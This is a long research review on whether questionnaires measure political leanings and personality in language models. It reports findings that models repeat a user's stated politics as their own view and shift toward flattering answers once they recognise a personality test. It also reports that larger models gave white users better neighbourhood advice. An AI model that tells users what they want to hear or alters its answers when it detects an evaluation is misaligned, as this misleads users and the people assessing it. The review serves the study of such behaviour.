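At the largest size, the assistant and the preference model leaned the same way on 127 of the 133 sets (95.5%). Agreement at the other sizes was between 88.7% and 96.2%, except for the 3.5-billion-parameter models, where it was 76.7%. This supports the explanation that the assistants' answers changed because the preference models rewarded those answers.

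It is weaker evidence about the raters. A preference model begins as a base model and then learns from raters' choices, so it may have kept some preferences from its original training text. It would be useful to compare how often the base model already leaned the same way. The percentages also show only the direction of each lean, not its strength.

Perez and colleagues suggested that the political views could be an unintended effect of who the raters were. A rater may find one style of answer more helpful without thinking about politics, and training the preference model on that judgement can affect how it scores answers on subjects the rater never considered. The experiment did not vary the raters, so its results can't show whether this explanation is right.

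A developer may be able to spot some of these effects before training a large assistant. The 3.5-billion-parameter preference model correctly predicted the direction of the 52-billion-parameter assistant's answers on 91.7% of the sets.

### Repeating the user's opinion

Sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer that the user appears to favour, did not depend on RLHF. Perez and colleagues measured it by putting a short invented biography before each question. For politics, they combined 17 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz with 300 biographies of liberals and 300 of conservatives.

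In one example, a retired oil executive from Dallas introduced himself as a conservative and asked whether the assistant would prefer a smaller or a bigger government. The assistant chose a smaller one. When a liberal woman from San Francisco asked the same question, it chose a bigger one. Each time, it presented the answer as its own view.

Larger models matched the user's opinion more often. On questions about philosophy and about research on language models, more than 90% of the largest models' answers did so. The rate was similar after any number of RLHF steps, including zero. Human feedback therefore neither created nor removed the tendency, though the preference models gave higher scores to answers that showed it.

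Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn to match a user's views from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. A model's political score, when measured without a user biography in the prompt, may therefore be a poor guide to the answers it would give a user who has mentioned their politics.

### Comparing models with American polls

Santurkar and colleagues measured whose opinions a model's answers resembled. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls that ran between 2017 and 2021. They compared nine models' answers with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it, defined by characteristics such as party, income and religion.

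They called their measure of similarity alignment:

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, not counting refusal. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of answers into the other. Moving all the answers by one option gives a distance of 1, so the largest possible distance is N − 1.

Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options on a question, and a model always chooses the first. To match the model, 30% of people's answers would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the alignment is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The table compares this model with three others.

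| Model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same split as the people | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the last option | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly gets an alignment score of 0.83 without any information about public opinion, which is higher than the score of a model that always gives the most popular answer. A base model can therefore score high because its answers are evenly spread.

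The next table shows how closely each model's answers matched those of liberals and conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues classed ada, davinci, j1-grande and j1-jumbo as base models, although they noted that the companies' descriptions were incomplete. The others had further training on human demonstrations or feedback.

| Model | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.798 | 0.810 | −0.012 |
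| text-ada-001 | 0.696 | 0.707 | −0.011 |
| j1-grande | 0.786 | 0.800 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.788 | 0.780 | +0.008 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.792 | 0.796 | −0.004 |
| davinci | 0.774 | 0.773 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.715 | 0.707 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.767 | 0.748 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.721 | 0.683 | +0.038 |

The base model davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally. Text-davinci-003 matched both groups worse, with alignment 0.053 lower for liberals and 0.090 lower for conservatives. It was "more liberal" only in the sense that it matched liberals slightly better than conservatives.

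Santurkar and colleagues described AI21's further-trained model, j1-grande-v2-beta, as similar to the base models. But on ideology, its answers shifted from matching conservatives slightly better to matching liberals slightly better. The difference between text-ada-001 and ada was almost zero, so a liberal shift did not appear in every pair.

The reversal was clearer for education and income. Among education groups, davinci's answers best matched those of people who had not finished high school (0.801) and least matched those of people with postgraduate education (0.775). Text-davinci-003 matched the postgraduate group best (0.716) and the group that had not finished high school worst (0.684). It also matched people with high incomes better than people with low incomes, whereas davinci did the opposite.

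These patterns resemble the demographics of the workers that OpenAI described in a 2022 paper on training with human feedback. Many were young and had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues did not claim to have traced the models' opinions to these workers, because OpenAI had not published the data or the list of workers behind its commercial models.

### Losing the spread of opinion

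Text-davinci-003 matched every group worse partly because it nearly always gave the same answer to a question, typically assigning more than 99% of the probability to one option. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Human groups are rarely so united, and even Democrats disagree among themselves on subjects such as gun control.

To separate this effect from a change of opinion, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted the human data so that almost everyone in each group appeared to choose that group's most common answer, then repeated the comparison on controversial topics. Text-davinci-003's answers matched the adjusted views of liberals and moderates well. In the example above, this adjustment would put everyone on the first option and raise the alignment of a model that always chose it from 0.67 to 1.00.

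The model had therefore learned which answers were common among liberals and moderates but lost most of the disagreement within these groups. If 60% of a group supports a policy and a model used in place of survey respondents always gives the majority's answer, the survey will miss the other 40%.

Telling the models to answer as members of a particular group helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide people. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the groups, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

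Zhang and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that low variety is common but not universal in newer models. They did not compare the same models before and after training on human feedback, so the survey can't show how much of the low variety came from that training.

Refusals also became less common in OpinionQA. On average, davinci gave the refusal option 13.7% of the probability, while text-davinci-003 gave it 2.0%, close to the human rate of 1.5%. Davinci's higher figure may not reflect reluctance to answer, since a model that spread its probability evenly over five options, including refusal, would give refusal 20%.

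Text-davinci-003's liberal lean also varied by topic. On religion, both it and text-davinci-002 matched conservatives best. This result is less certain than the overall one because only 12 of the questions were about religion.

A model's consistency score measures how often the group it matched best on one topic was also the group it matched best overall, with 1 meaning the same group on every topic. Averaged across characteristics such as ideology, education and religion, the score was 0.562 for davinci and 0.575 for text-davinci-003. The later model gave more extreme answers, but it did not represent one social group much more consistently.

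### Why the comparisons differ

Perez and colleagues can attribute changes to RLHF with more confidence than Santurkar and colleagues can, because they followed the same models through training. But they studied one company's models, trained only for helpfulness, and different raters could have led the models to express different views. Santurkar and colleagues studied models that outside developers could use and compared their answers with those of real people, but those models differed in more than their human feedback.

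The difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 is especially hard to interpret. According to Santurkar and colleagues, who relied on public information, text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002. Davinci was therefore not the direct starting point for text-davinci-003, and some of the differences between the two could come from the original training of code-davinci-002.

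Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 avoids this problem. Santurkar and colleagues described text-davinci-002 as trained on examples written by people and text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning. The difference between alignment with liberals and alignment with conservatives doubled from 0.019 in the earlier model to 0.038 in the later one, while alignment with both groups fell. This is consistent with reinforcement learning strengthening the lean and narrowing the answers, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions.

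Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions an Anthropic model's answers resembled. This may not conflict with the results above, because their study compared the model's answers with opinions in different countries. A model's answers could shift from moderate to liberal American opinions and still be closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians or Turks.

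### What base models answer

Rozado tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored near the political centre, as expected if post-training created the whole political lean, but most of their scores were indistinguishable from what random answers would produce.

On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. The rate rose to 60% in a second version of the experiment, which left out the closing phrase that prompted the model to choose an option and also changed some settings.

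The base models' answers were hard to classify even when they appeared valid. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to identify which option each response expressed, then checked a sample himself. He agreed with its classification for 93% of the sampled responses from conversational models, but only 56% of those from base models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 for the conversational models and 0.41 for the base models.

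A score near the centre can come from moderate answers or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. Rozado thought the base models' scores came from answers cancelling out, and he called the results inconclusive. A base model could have learned a political lean from its original training text but be unable to answer a questionnaire coherently enough to show it. Post-training could then reveal the lean by teaching the model to answer coherently, even if the post-training examples were politically neutral.

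Rozado's 2025 study gives some support to this possibility. Base models again scored near the centre on political tests, but they leaned mildly left on his three measures of free text (partisan phrases, policy proposals and comments on public figures). On the combined measure, every base model was closer to neutral than the least biased conversational model.

Rozado warned that the mild lean might be an artefact of incoherent text, which makes political bias harder to measure. But random errors would normally weaken a lean, and would be unlikely to shift three measures in the same direction. Errors shared between measures are a more serious concern, because the same chatbot judged two of the three. The results are consistent with the original training data producing a mild lean, which post-training then strengthens or makes easier to see. Feng and colleagues' experiments with partisan text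 also support a role for training data.

### Which stage of training moves the answers?

More than one stage of training can change a model's answers. Perez and colleagues changed stated views with RLHF, while Rozado shifted GPT-3.5's political scores with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. He trained left-wing and right-wing versions, and another on 14,293 texts meant to combine both perspectives. This last version scored closer to the centre on average. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken a political lean without reinforcement learning.

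These experiments do not show how much each stage of training contributed to the lean of a commercial chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to give the same test to one model after its original training, after supervised fine-tuning and after training on human preferences. Comparing finished models from different years can't separate these effects, because developers change the training text, the examples and the feedback between models.

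Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, made such a comparison for personality. They collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released up to 2025 and converted each trait to a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated a score meant to capture social desirability bias:

score = (openness + conscientiousness + agreeableness − neuroticism − extraversion + 2) ÷ 5

On this measure, the results Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 work out to 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for their human comparison group. Across the 31 models, the score rose by an average of 0.047 a year. Newer models scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Agreeableness rose by 0.058 a year, or about 0.23 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

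Counting extraversion as undesirable is questionable, since people often see being outgoing as a good quality. But extraversion did not change significantly over time and accounts for only about 0.002 of the yearly rise. A bigger problem is that the scores came from several studies that used different questionnaires, and results for the same model can differ widely between questionnaires. If researchers tended to give newer models different tests from older ones, some of the trend could come from the tests.

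Cadei and Internò suggested that models become more agreeable because they learn from human feedback and from online text that increasingly includes earlier models' polite answers. Their data can't separate the two causes. The trend could also appear without a feedback loop between generations if the newer models in the sample had received more post-training than the older ones.

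## Do the scores measure in a model what they measure in a person?

Mostly, they do not. Some large models give orderly answers when researchers assign them characters to play. When a model has no character to play, its scores depend heavily on how the researchers worded, grouped and scored the items. Two teams looked for five separate Big Five traits in models' answers and did not find them.

### What psychologists check before they trust a score

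A personality score is informative about a person only because psychologists have tested the questionnaire on thousands of people. They check its reliability, which is how far a measurement comes out the same when repeated or reworded. They also check its validity, which is how far a score measures the thing it is said to measure. In practice they look for four things:

- The same person gets a similar score on another day or with slightly different wording.
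- People's answers to items about the same trait go together.
- Across many people, the items fall into the expected groups. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items whose answers rise and fall together, should find five groups in a Big Five inventory.
- The score agrees with other measures. It should correlate strongly with another test of the same trait (convergent validity), less strongly with tests of other traits (discriminant validity), and in the expected direction with related things such as aggression (criterion validity).

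Psychologists usually measure how well items go together with Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. An alpha of 0.7 or more usually counts as adequate. If r is 0.3, alpha is 0.81 for a scale of 10 items and 0.96 for a scale of 60. A long questionnaire can therefore have an excellent alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated, and alpha doesn't show why they are correlated.

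Psychologists repeat such checks when they translate a test or take it to a new country, because its items may work differently. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, argue for comparable standards for tests given to language models. Most early studies of models' personality skipped these checks.

### The case that some models pass

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough checks and reaches the most favourable conclusion. The first version covered only models from Google's PaLM family. A later revision covers 18 models, including GPT-4o from 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

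To get enough simulated respondents for these checks, the researchers combined 50 short biographies with 5 ways of introducing an item and 5 ways of presenting the answer scale, which made 1,250 respondents per model. One biography described someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Each respondent took two Big Five tests (a 300-item inventory and the 44-item Big Five Inventory) and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented each item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

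Training made the largest difference. Flan-PaLM 62B, which Google trained to follow instructions, had reliability figures in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The table shows two checks of validity for some models. The second column gives the average correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait. The third shows how much higher this is than the average correlation between different traits. The researchers wanted a gap of at least 0.40.

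| Model | Same trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |

Only 5 of the 18 models reached the required gap, and none of the six base models came close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were highly reliable and its two extraversion scores agreed well, but its scores for different traits still had an average correlation of about 0.56 (0.84 − 0.28). Its simulated respondents therefore varied less independently on the five traits than the reliability figures alone would suggest.

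Scores from the better models also correlated with other qualities much as they do in people. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness score correlated with the value it placed on achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59), which conscientious people also tend to value.

The researchers then tried to use prompts to set each trait at one of nine levels. The prompts combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Scores for the lowest and highest levels were clearly separated only in the larger models. In one version of Flan-PaLM, openness scores stayed near 3.00 when the prompt targeted other traits, but conscientiousness and neuroticism scores varied more.

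This is strong evidence that large models can turn a description of a character into consistent answers. But a model prompted with "extremely talkative" can answer consistently just by matching that phrase to items about talking.

### Can one model stand in for a population?

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) rejected the use of simulated respondents. They compared it to having one person take a test many times, playing someone different each time, and then using those answers to declare the test valid. The answers would show how well that person understands personality, but the person's own traits might have little effect on them.

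Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried to test models without personas in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. Factor analysis requires answers that vary, so researchers can hardly use it on a single model without a persona. They can get variation by assigning personas or by comparing many models, but they study different questions with each method.

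Personas are reasonable when a researcher wants a model to imitate survey respondents, but 1,250 simulated respondents built from 50 biographies vary much less than 1,250 people. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) reports that models often produce less diverse data than people do, and that descriptions based on a structured personality interview reduce the problem.

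Results from personas are largely irrelevant to a researcher who wants to describe the assistant that users meet. A valid profile would need evidence from the assistant's default answers, which have done much worse than the personas' answers.

### Scores that come from the scoring key

A model that tends to agree with statements whatever their content (acquiescence) can get a trait score without having the trait if the questionnaire has unequal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. For example, suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to all ten extraversion items. Reverse-keying turns a 4 into a 2, so the model's score depends only on how many items are reverse-keyed.

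| Reverse-keyed items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | (10 × 4) ÷ 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 of 10 | (7 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ 10 | 3.4 |
| 5 of 10 | (5 × 4 + 5 × 2) ÷ 10 | 3.0 |
| 7 of 10 | (3 × 4 + 7 × 2) ÷ 10 | 2.6 |

The model gives the same answer in every row. If a questionnaire had three reverse-keyed items for extraversion and seven for neuroticism, this model would score 3.4 on the first trait and 2.6 on the second, and a researcher could describe it as fairly outgoing and calm.

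Something very close to this happened in Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*. They gave about 1,000 Big Five items to five base models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and OPT. When the prompt listed the answers without letters, four of the five models chose "very accurate" for every item. All four had exactly the same scores:

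| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 3.38 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 3.62 |
| People | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 |

When every normal item scores 5 and every reverse-keyed item scores 1, an openness score of 3.38 means only that about 60% of the openness items were normal, and a neuroticism score of 3.62 means that about 66% of the neuroticism items were. The openness and extraversion scores therefore reflect the questionnaire's mix of normal and reverse-keyed items, even though they look like human scores.

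Song and colleagues also replaced the statement with blank space, and the models' preferred answer stayed the same. Reversing the order of lettered options, which makes no difference in people, changed the models' scores. GPT-NeoX 20B's neuroticism score, for example, fell from 3.60 to 2.38. They tried to correct for each model's preferred answer, which made the choices more varied, but the order of the options then affected the scores again.

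Base models are not trained to answer questions, so these failures are weak evidence about chatbots. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models with the 300-item inventory. They used three prompts from the earlier studies by Jiang, Miotto, Huang and their colleagues, adjusted to use the same five-point scale. The three prompts produced very different scores, and in a large majority of comparisons the difference was statistically significant for every trait. The prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the scores. It does show that the scores in the three original studies are not comparable, much as Röttger and colleagues found for forced-choice political tests.

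Reversing the scale also changed the chatbots' scores. ChatGPT's scores changed most when 1 meant "agree" and 5 meant "disagree". Questionnaires more often use 5 for agreement, so ChatGPT may have followed the usual convention instead of the prompt's instruction, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

Sühr and colleagues measured directly how often chatbots agreed with a statement and its opposite. They gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, using the versions of GPT from June 2023, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. Their measure was:

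agree bias = average score on normal items − average score on reverse-keyed items, after reversal

A consistent respondent gets about the same score on both kinds of item, so the bias is close to 0, as it was for people on average. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5, which means their answers to the two kinds of item averaged 3.75, on the "agree" side of the scale. They tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, equivalent to an average answer of 3.3. This bias was higher than 89% of people's, but not high enough to rule out chance.

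### Looking for the five traits

A questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reverse-keyed items would cancel out the effect of this habit on the average score, but it wouldn't ensure that the items measured five traits. Sühr and colleagues tested for the five traits with the BFI-2, a 60-item inventory that psychologists designed to separate them clearly. The models answered it as 100 different personas, sometimes with each item in a fresh conversation and sometimes with all the items in a single conversation.

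In human data, the items form five distinct blocks. None of the three models produced this pattern in any version of the experiment. GPT-4's answers showed some separation between normal and reverse-keyed items, and the other two models' answers showed less.

The researchers then measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is usually the minimum. The table shows the results when all the items were in one conversation.

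| | Alpha | One factor for each trait | Three sub-traits within each trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit on the simplest structure. Its answers to the items correlated, but not in the pattern the five-trait theory predicts, so its high alpha isn't evidence that the test measured those traits reliably.

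With one factor for each trait, the statistical model fitted GPT-4's answers and people's answers about equally well, and neither fit met the 0.95 standard. Including finer traits, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, brought the human fit close to the standard and made GPT-4's much worse. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree raised the human fit to an acceptable or nearly acceptable level, but the calculation failed for every language model.

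These results conflict less with those of Serapio-García and colleagues than they seem to. Both teams found high reliability when models played characters, but Serapio-García and colleagues focused on correlations between tests and treated factor structure as a side analysis. They also used 60 items for each trait, compared with 12 in the BFI-2. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, that difference alone raises alpha from 0.84 to 0.96. Sühr and colleagues also acknowledged that PaLM may have been better than their three models at simulating a range of human personalities.

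Later work reached a similar conclusion with other models. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) compared the structure of people's and three language models' answers to two established personality questionnaires. It found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar qualities in people and models, and that models might not have those qualities at all.

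### Flattering answers and test recognition

GPT-4's high score on a lie scale had already suggested social desirability bias, and reverse-keying does not remove it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues changed the strength of this bias without changing the items.

The study used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items the model saw at once, from 1 to 20. Each group of items went into a new conversation, so the model had no access to earlier groups. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 runs.

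| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction people consider desirable. GPT-4 scored near the middle of the scale on most traits with single items, but with 20 items it had the kind, diligent and calm profile that other researchers reported for 2023 chatbots.

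Salecha and colleagues suspected that models recognised a personality test more easily when they saw more of its items. They showed models five random items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then showed it one item at a time, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once.

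In a longer list of items, one flattering answer could lead a model to give more. This can't explain a shift when the model sees only one item, so the second test's result supports recognition as a cause. "Recognition" here need only mean that words associated with personality tests make certain answers more probable. It doesn't require an intention to impress anyone.

Recognizing the test does not explain how far scores shifted in every model. When the number of items rose from 1 to 10, scores shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations in GPT-4 and 0.98 in Llama 3, but by only 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.29 in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5, which was much worse at identifying the test, shifted by 0.48. The researchers reported that larger and more recent models were more biased. That holds within each company's models, but Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, was less biased than GPT-3.5. The researchers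 also dated all the experiments between August and December 2023, but Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out in 2024, so at least those results must be later.

The shift remained when the researchers paraphrased the items, shuffled them or changed the temperature. Reversing every item with negations roughly halved it, from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations in GPT-4. A tendency to agree with items may therefore explain part of the shift, but it can't explain all of it.

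### The models of 2026

More capable models are less prone to favour one end of the answer scale, but their answers still don't separate into the five traits, and their scores still depend on which items researchers use.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the 300-item Big Five inventory to 46 open-weight models and 10 commercial ones in their default state, with no personas. The commercial models included versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Grok 4.2 available in April 2026. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0.

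The researchers separated a trait from a habit of favouring one end of the scale. If F is a model's average answer to normal items and R is its average answer to reverse-keyed items, before reversal, then on a five-point scale:

trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

A model with F = 4.2 and R = 3.4 has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8. It would score 4.2 on the normal items alone and 2.6 on the reverse-keyed items alone, so a researcher could make the same model look very high or fairly low on the trait by choosing which items to use.

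People who agree more with normal items usually agree less with reverse-keyed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between F and R was −0.82 across 20,993 people. Across the 56 models it was +0.68. The researchers converted such correlations into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias:

share = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, this gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation made almost no difference, so negation was not the cause. Agreeing too much was not the only cause either, because some models favoured the low end of the scale.

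The 81% to 90% share can make the bias seem larger than it is. It describes differences between models, so it would be high even with a modest bias if all the models had nearly the same trait level. The size of the bias is a better guide to progress. Five of the open-weight models, most of them small, still gave the same number for every item, as Song and colleagues' base models had. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the difference was not statistically significant.

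Response bias also explains many of the high reliability figures in earlier work. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including 24 that measure willingness to take risks. Alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96 on those with few or no reverse-keyed items, but on balanced ones the items barely correlated with one another. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models, compared with −0.41 for people.

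Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested a much larger set, 244 models from 49 families. They asked whether Big Five inventories describe language models appropriately, whether the scores capture differences between models, and whether the answers have the same internal structure as people's.

The researchers assessed five inventories for content validity, or whether the items are relevant to what the test should measure. Items written for people did not meet the standard, but items adapted for language models could. Meyer and colleagues give the example of "I like to go to parties", which presupposes a body and a social life.

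Even with better wording, the inventory was almost useless for telling one model from another, because differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five trait scales also measured nearly the same thing. Their correlations were at least 0.92, which means they shared at least about 85% of their variation, so scoring each trait separately adds very little.

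Training may explain part of this pattern. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, training appeared to shift scores towards socially desirable traits. If training makes answers kinder, more diligent and calmer together, these traits will rise and fall together across models. The scores would then form a single dimension, from less to more flattering, instead of several traits. A shared response bias could have a similar effect on unbalanced scales.

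Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the models' trait scores were mostly near the middle of the scale. Their results may differ because they presented items one at a time, which also kept GPT-4's scores near the middle in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. No one has repeated that experiment on the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the effect of showing many items at once has grown or shrunk.

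Repeatability is also still a problem. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites Tosato and colleagues, who found that personality scores changed with paraphrasing, item order and conversation history. Results outside personality are mixed. Nguyen and Ahmad found that many answers about cultural values were unreliable, while *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found moderate reliability on tests of sexism, racism and morality.

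Researchers disagree about whether a better questionnaire would help. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues compared models' answers with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that models did not fully meet any of them. Meyer and colleagues are more cautious. They think models may lack stable dispositions, or may have ones that tests written for people can't detect. One improvement they suggest is to reverse the answer scale for half the items, which could separate response bias from content without rewriting any questions, but they have not yet tested it.

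## Do questionnaire answers predict what a model does?

There is little evidence that models scoring higher than others on a trait or value also act on it more in tasks that never mention the questionnaire. Psychologists call this link ecological validity, and they have at least some evidence of it in people. Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly found that a model's default scores predicted its behaviour poorly, although some of their measures of behaviour have problems too.

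### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 2.5, three established tests:

- the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, with 22 statements such as "Women are too easily offended"
- the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, with 8 questions about Black people's place in society
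- the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 30 questions

The study presented each item separately and ran every test five times. To measure reliability, it changed the prompt and calculated the share of answers that stayed the same. The table shows the lowest and highest shares among the models, where 1 means that no answer changed.

| Change to the prompt | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
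| Item reworded | 0.41–0.74 | 0.33–0.88 | 0.41–0.85 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 0.19–0.91 | 0.00–0.90 | 0.40–0.72 |
| "Your answer:" changed to "Your answer?" | 0.80–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 | 0.61–0.97 |

The researchers called this moderate reliability. Rewording the items also changed the answers of 144 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as they were. The order of the options was a bigger problem. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B changed every answer when the order was reversed and none when the punctuation changed, which is what would happen if it chose options by their number or position.

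Scores on the different tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.53). Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.28). With 17 models, only the correlation between sexism and racism is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

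Jung and colleagues then gave 16 of the models a realistic task for each test:

- **Reference letters.** The models wrote 24 letters for a woman called Kelly and 24 for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes, such as "brilliant" for men and "caring" for women.
- **Housing advice.** A user who mentioned being white or Black asked where to live in one of ten American cities. The models picked five neighbourhoods from a list of 20, and the researchers compared how prosperous the recommended areas were.
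- **Moral advice.** The models advised on 227 dilemmas, such as whether an employee should tell colleagues about an event from which her boss had excluded them. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the moral foundation in question. Its judgements matched human ones 88% of the time.

Models that scored lower on the sexism and racism tests tended to show more bias in the tasks. The researchers describe these negative correlations as weak to strong in one passage and moderate to strong in another. For the five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

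Model size probably explains much of the racism result. Within most families, larger models scored lower on the racism test but gave white users better neighbourhoods by a wider margin, so a low score was no sign of equal treatment. The gap in the prosperity index rose from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 for the larger ones. For Gemma 3 1B it was only 0.01. To send white and Black users to different areas, a model must have learned something about those areas, and a very small model may not have. Larger models may have learned both the acceptable answer to a question about race and how Chicago's neighbourhoods differ socially.

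The sexism result is less certain because one of the five word lists has a flaw. For each list, the researchers calculated the odds that a word in the letters came from it, and compared the odds for men and women. They averaged the five ratios, so a score above 1 means the letters are stereotyped. But the published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her dedication" adds to the count and "his dedication" does not.

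Take two invented letters of 300 words that differ only in their pronouns. Each has 6 other communal words, 8 possessive pronouns ("her" or "his") and 2 object pronouns ("her" or "him"):

communal words in Kelly's letter = 6 + 8 + 2 = 16, so the odds are 16 ÷ 284 = 0.056

communal words in Joseph's letter = 6 + 2 = 8, so the odds are 8 ÷ 292 = 0.027

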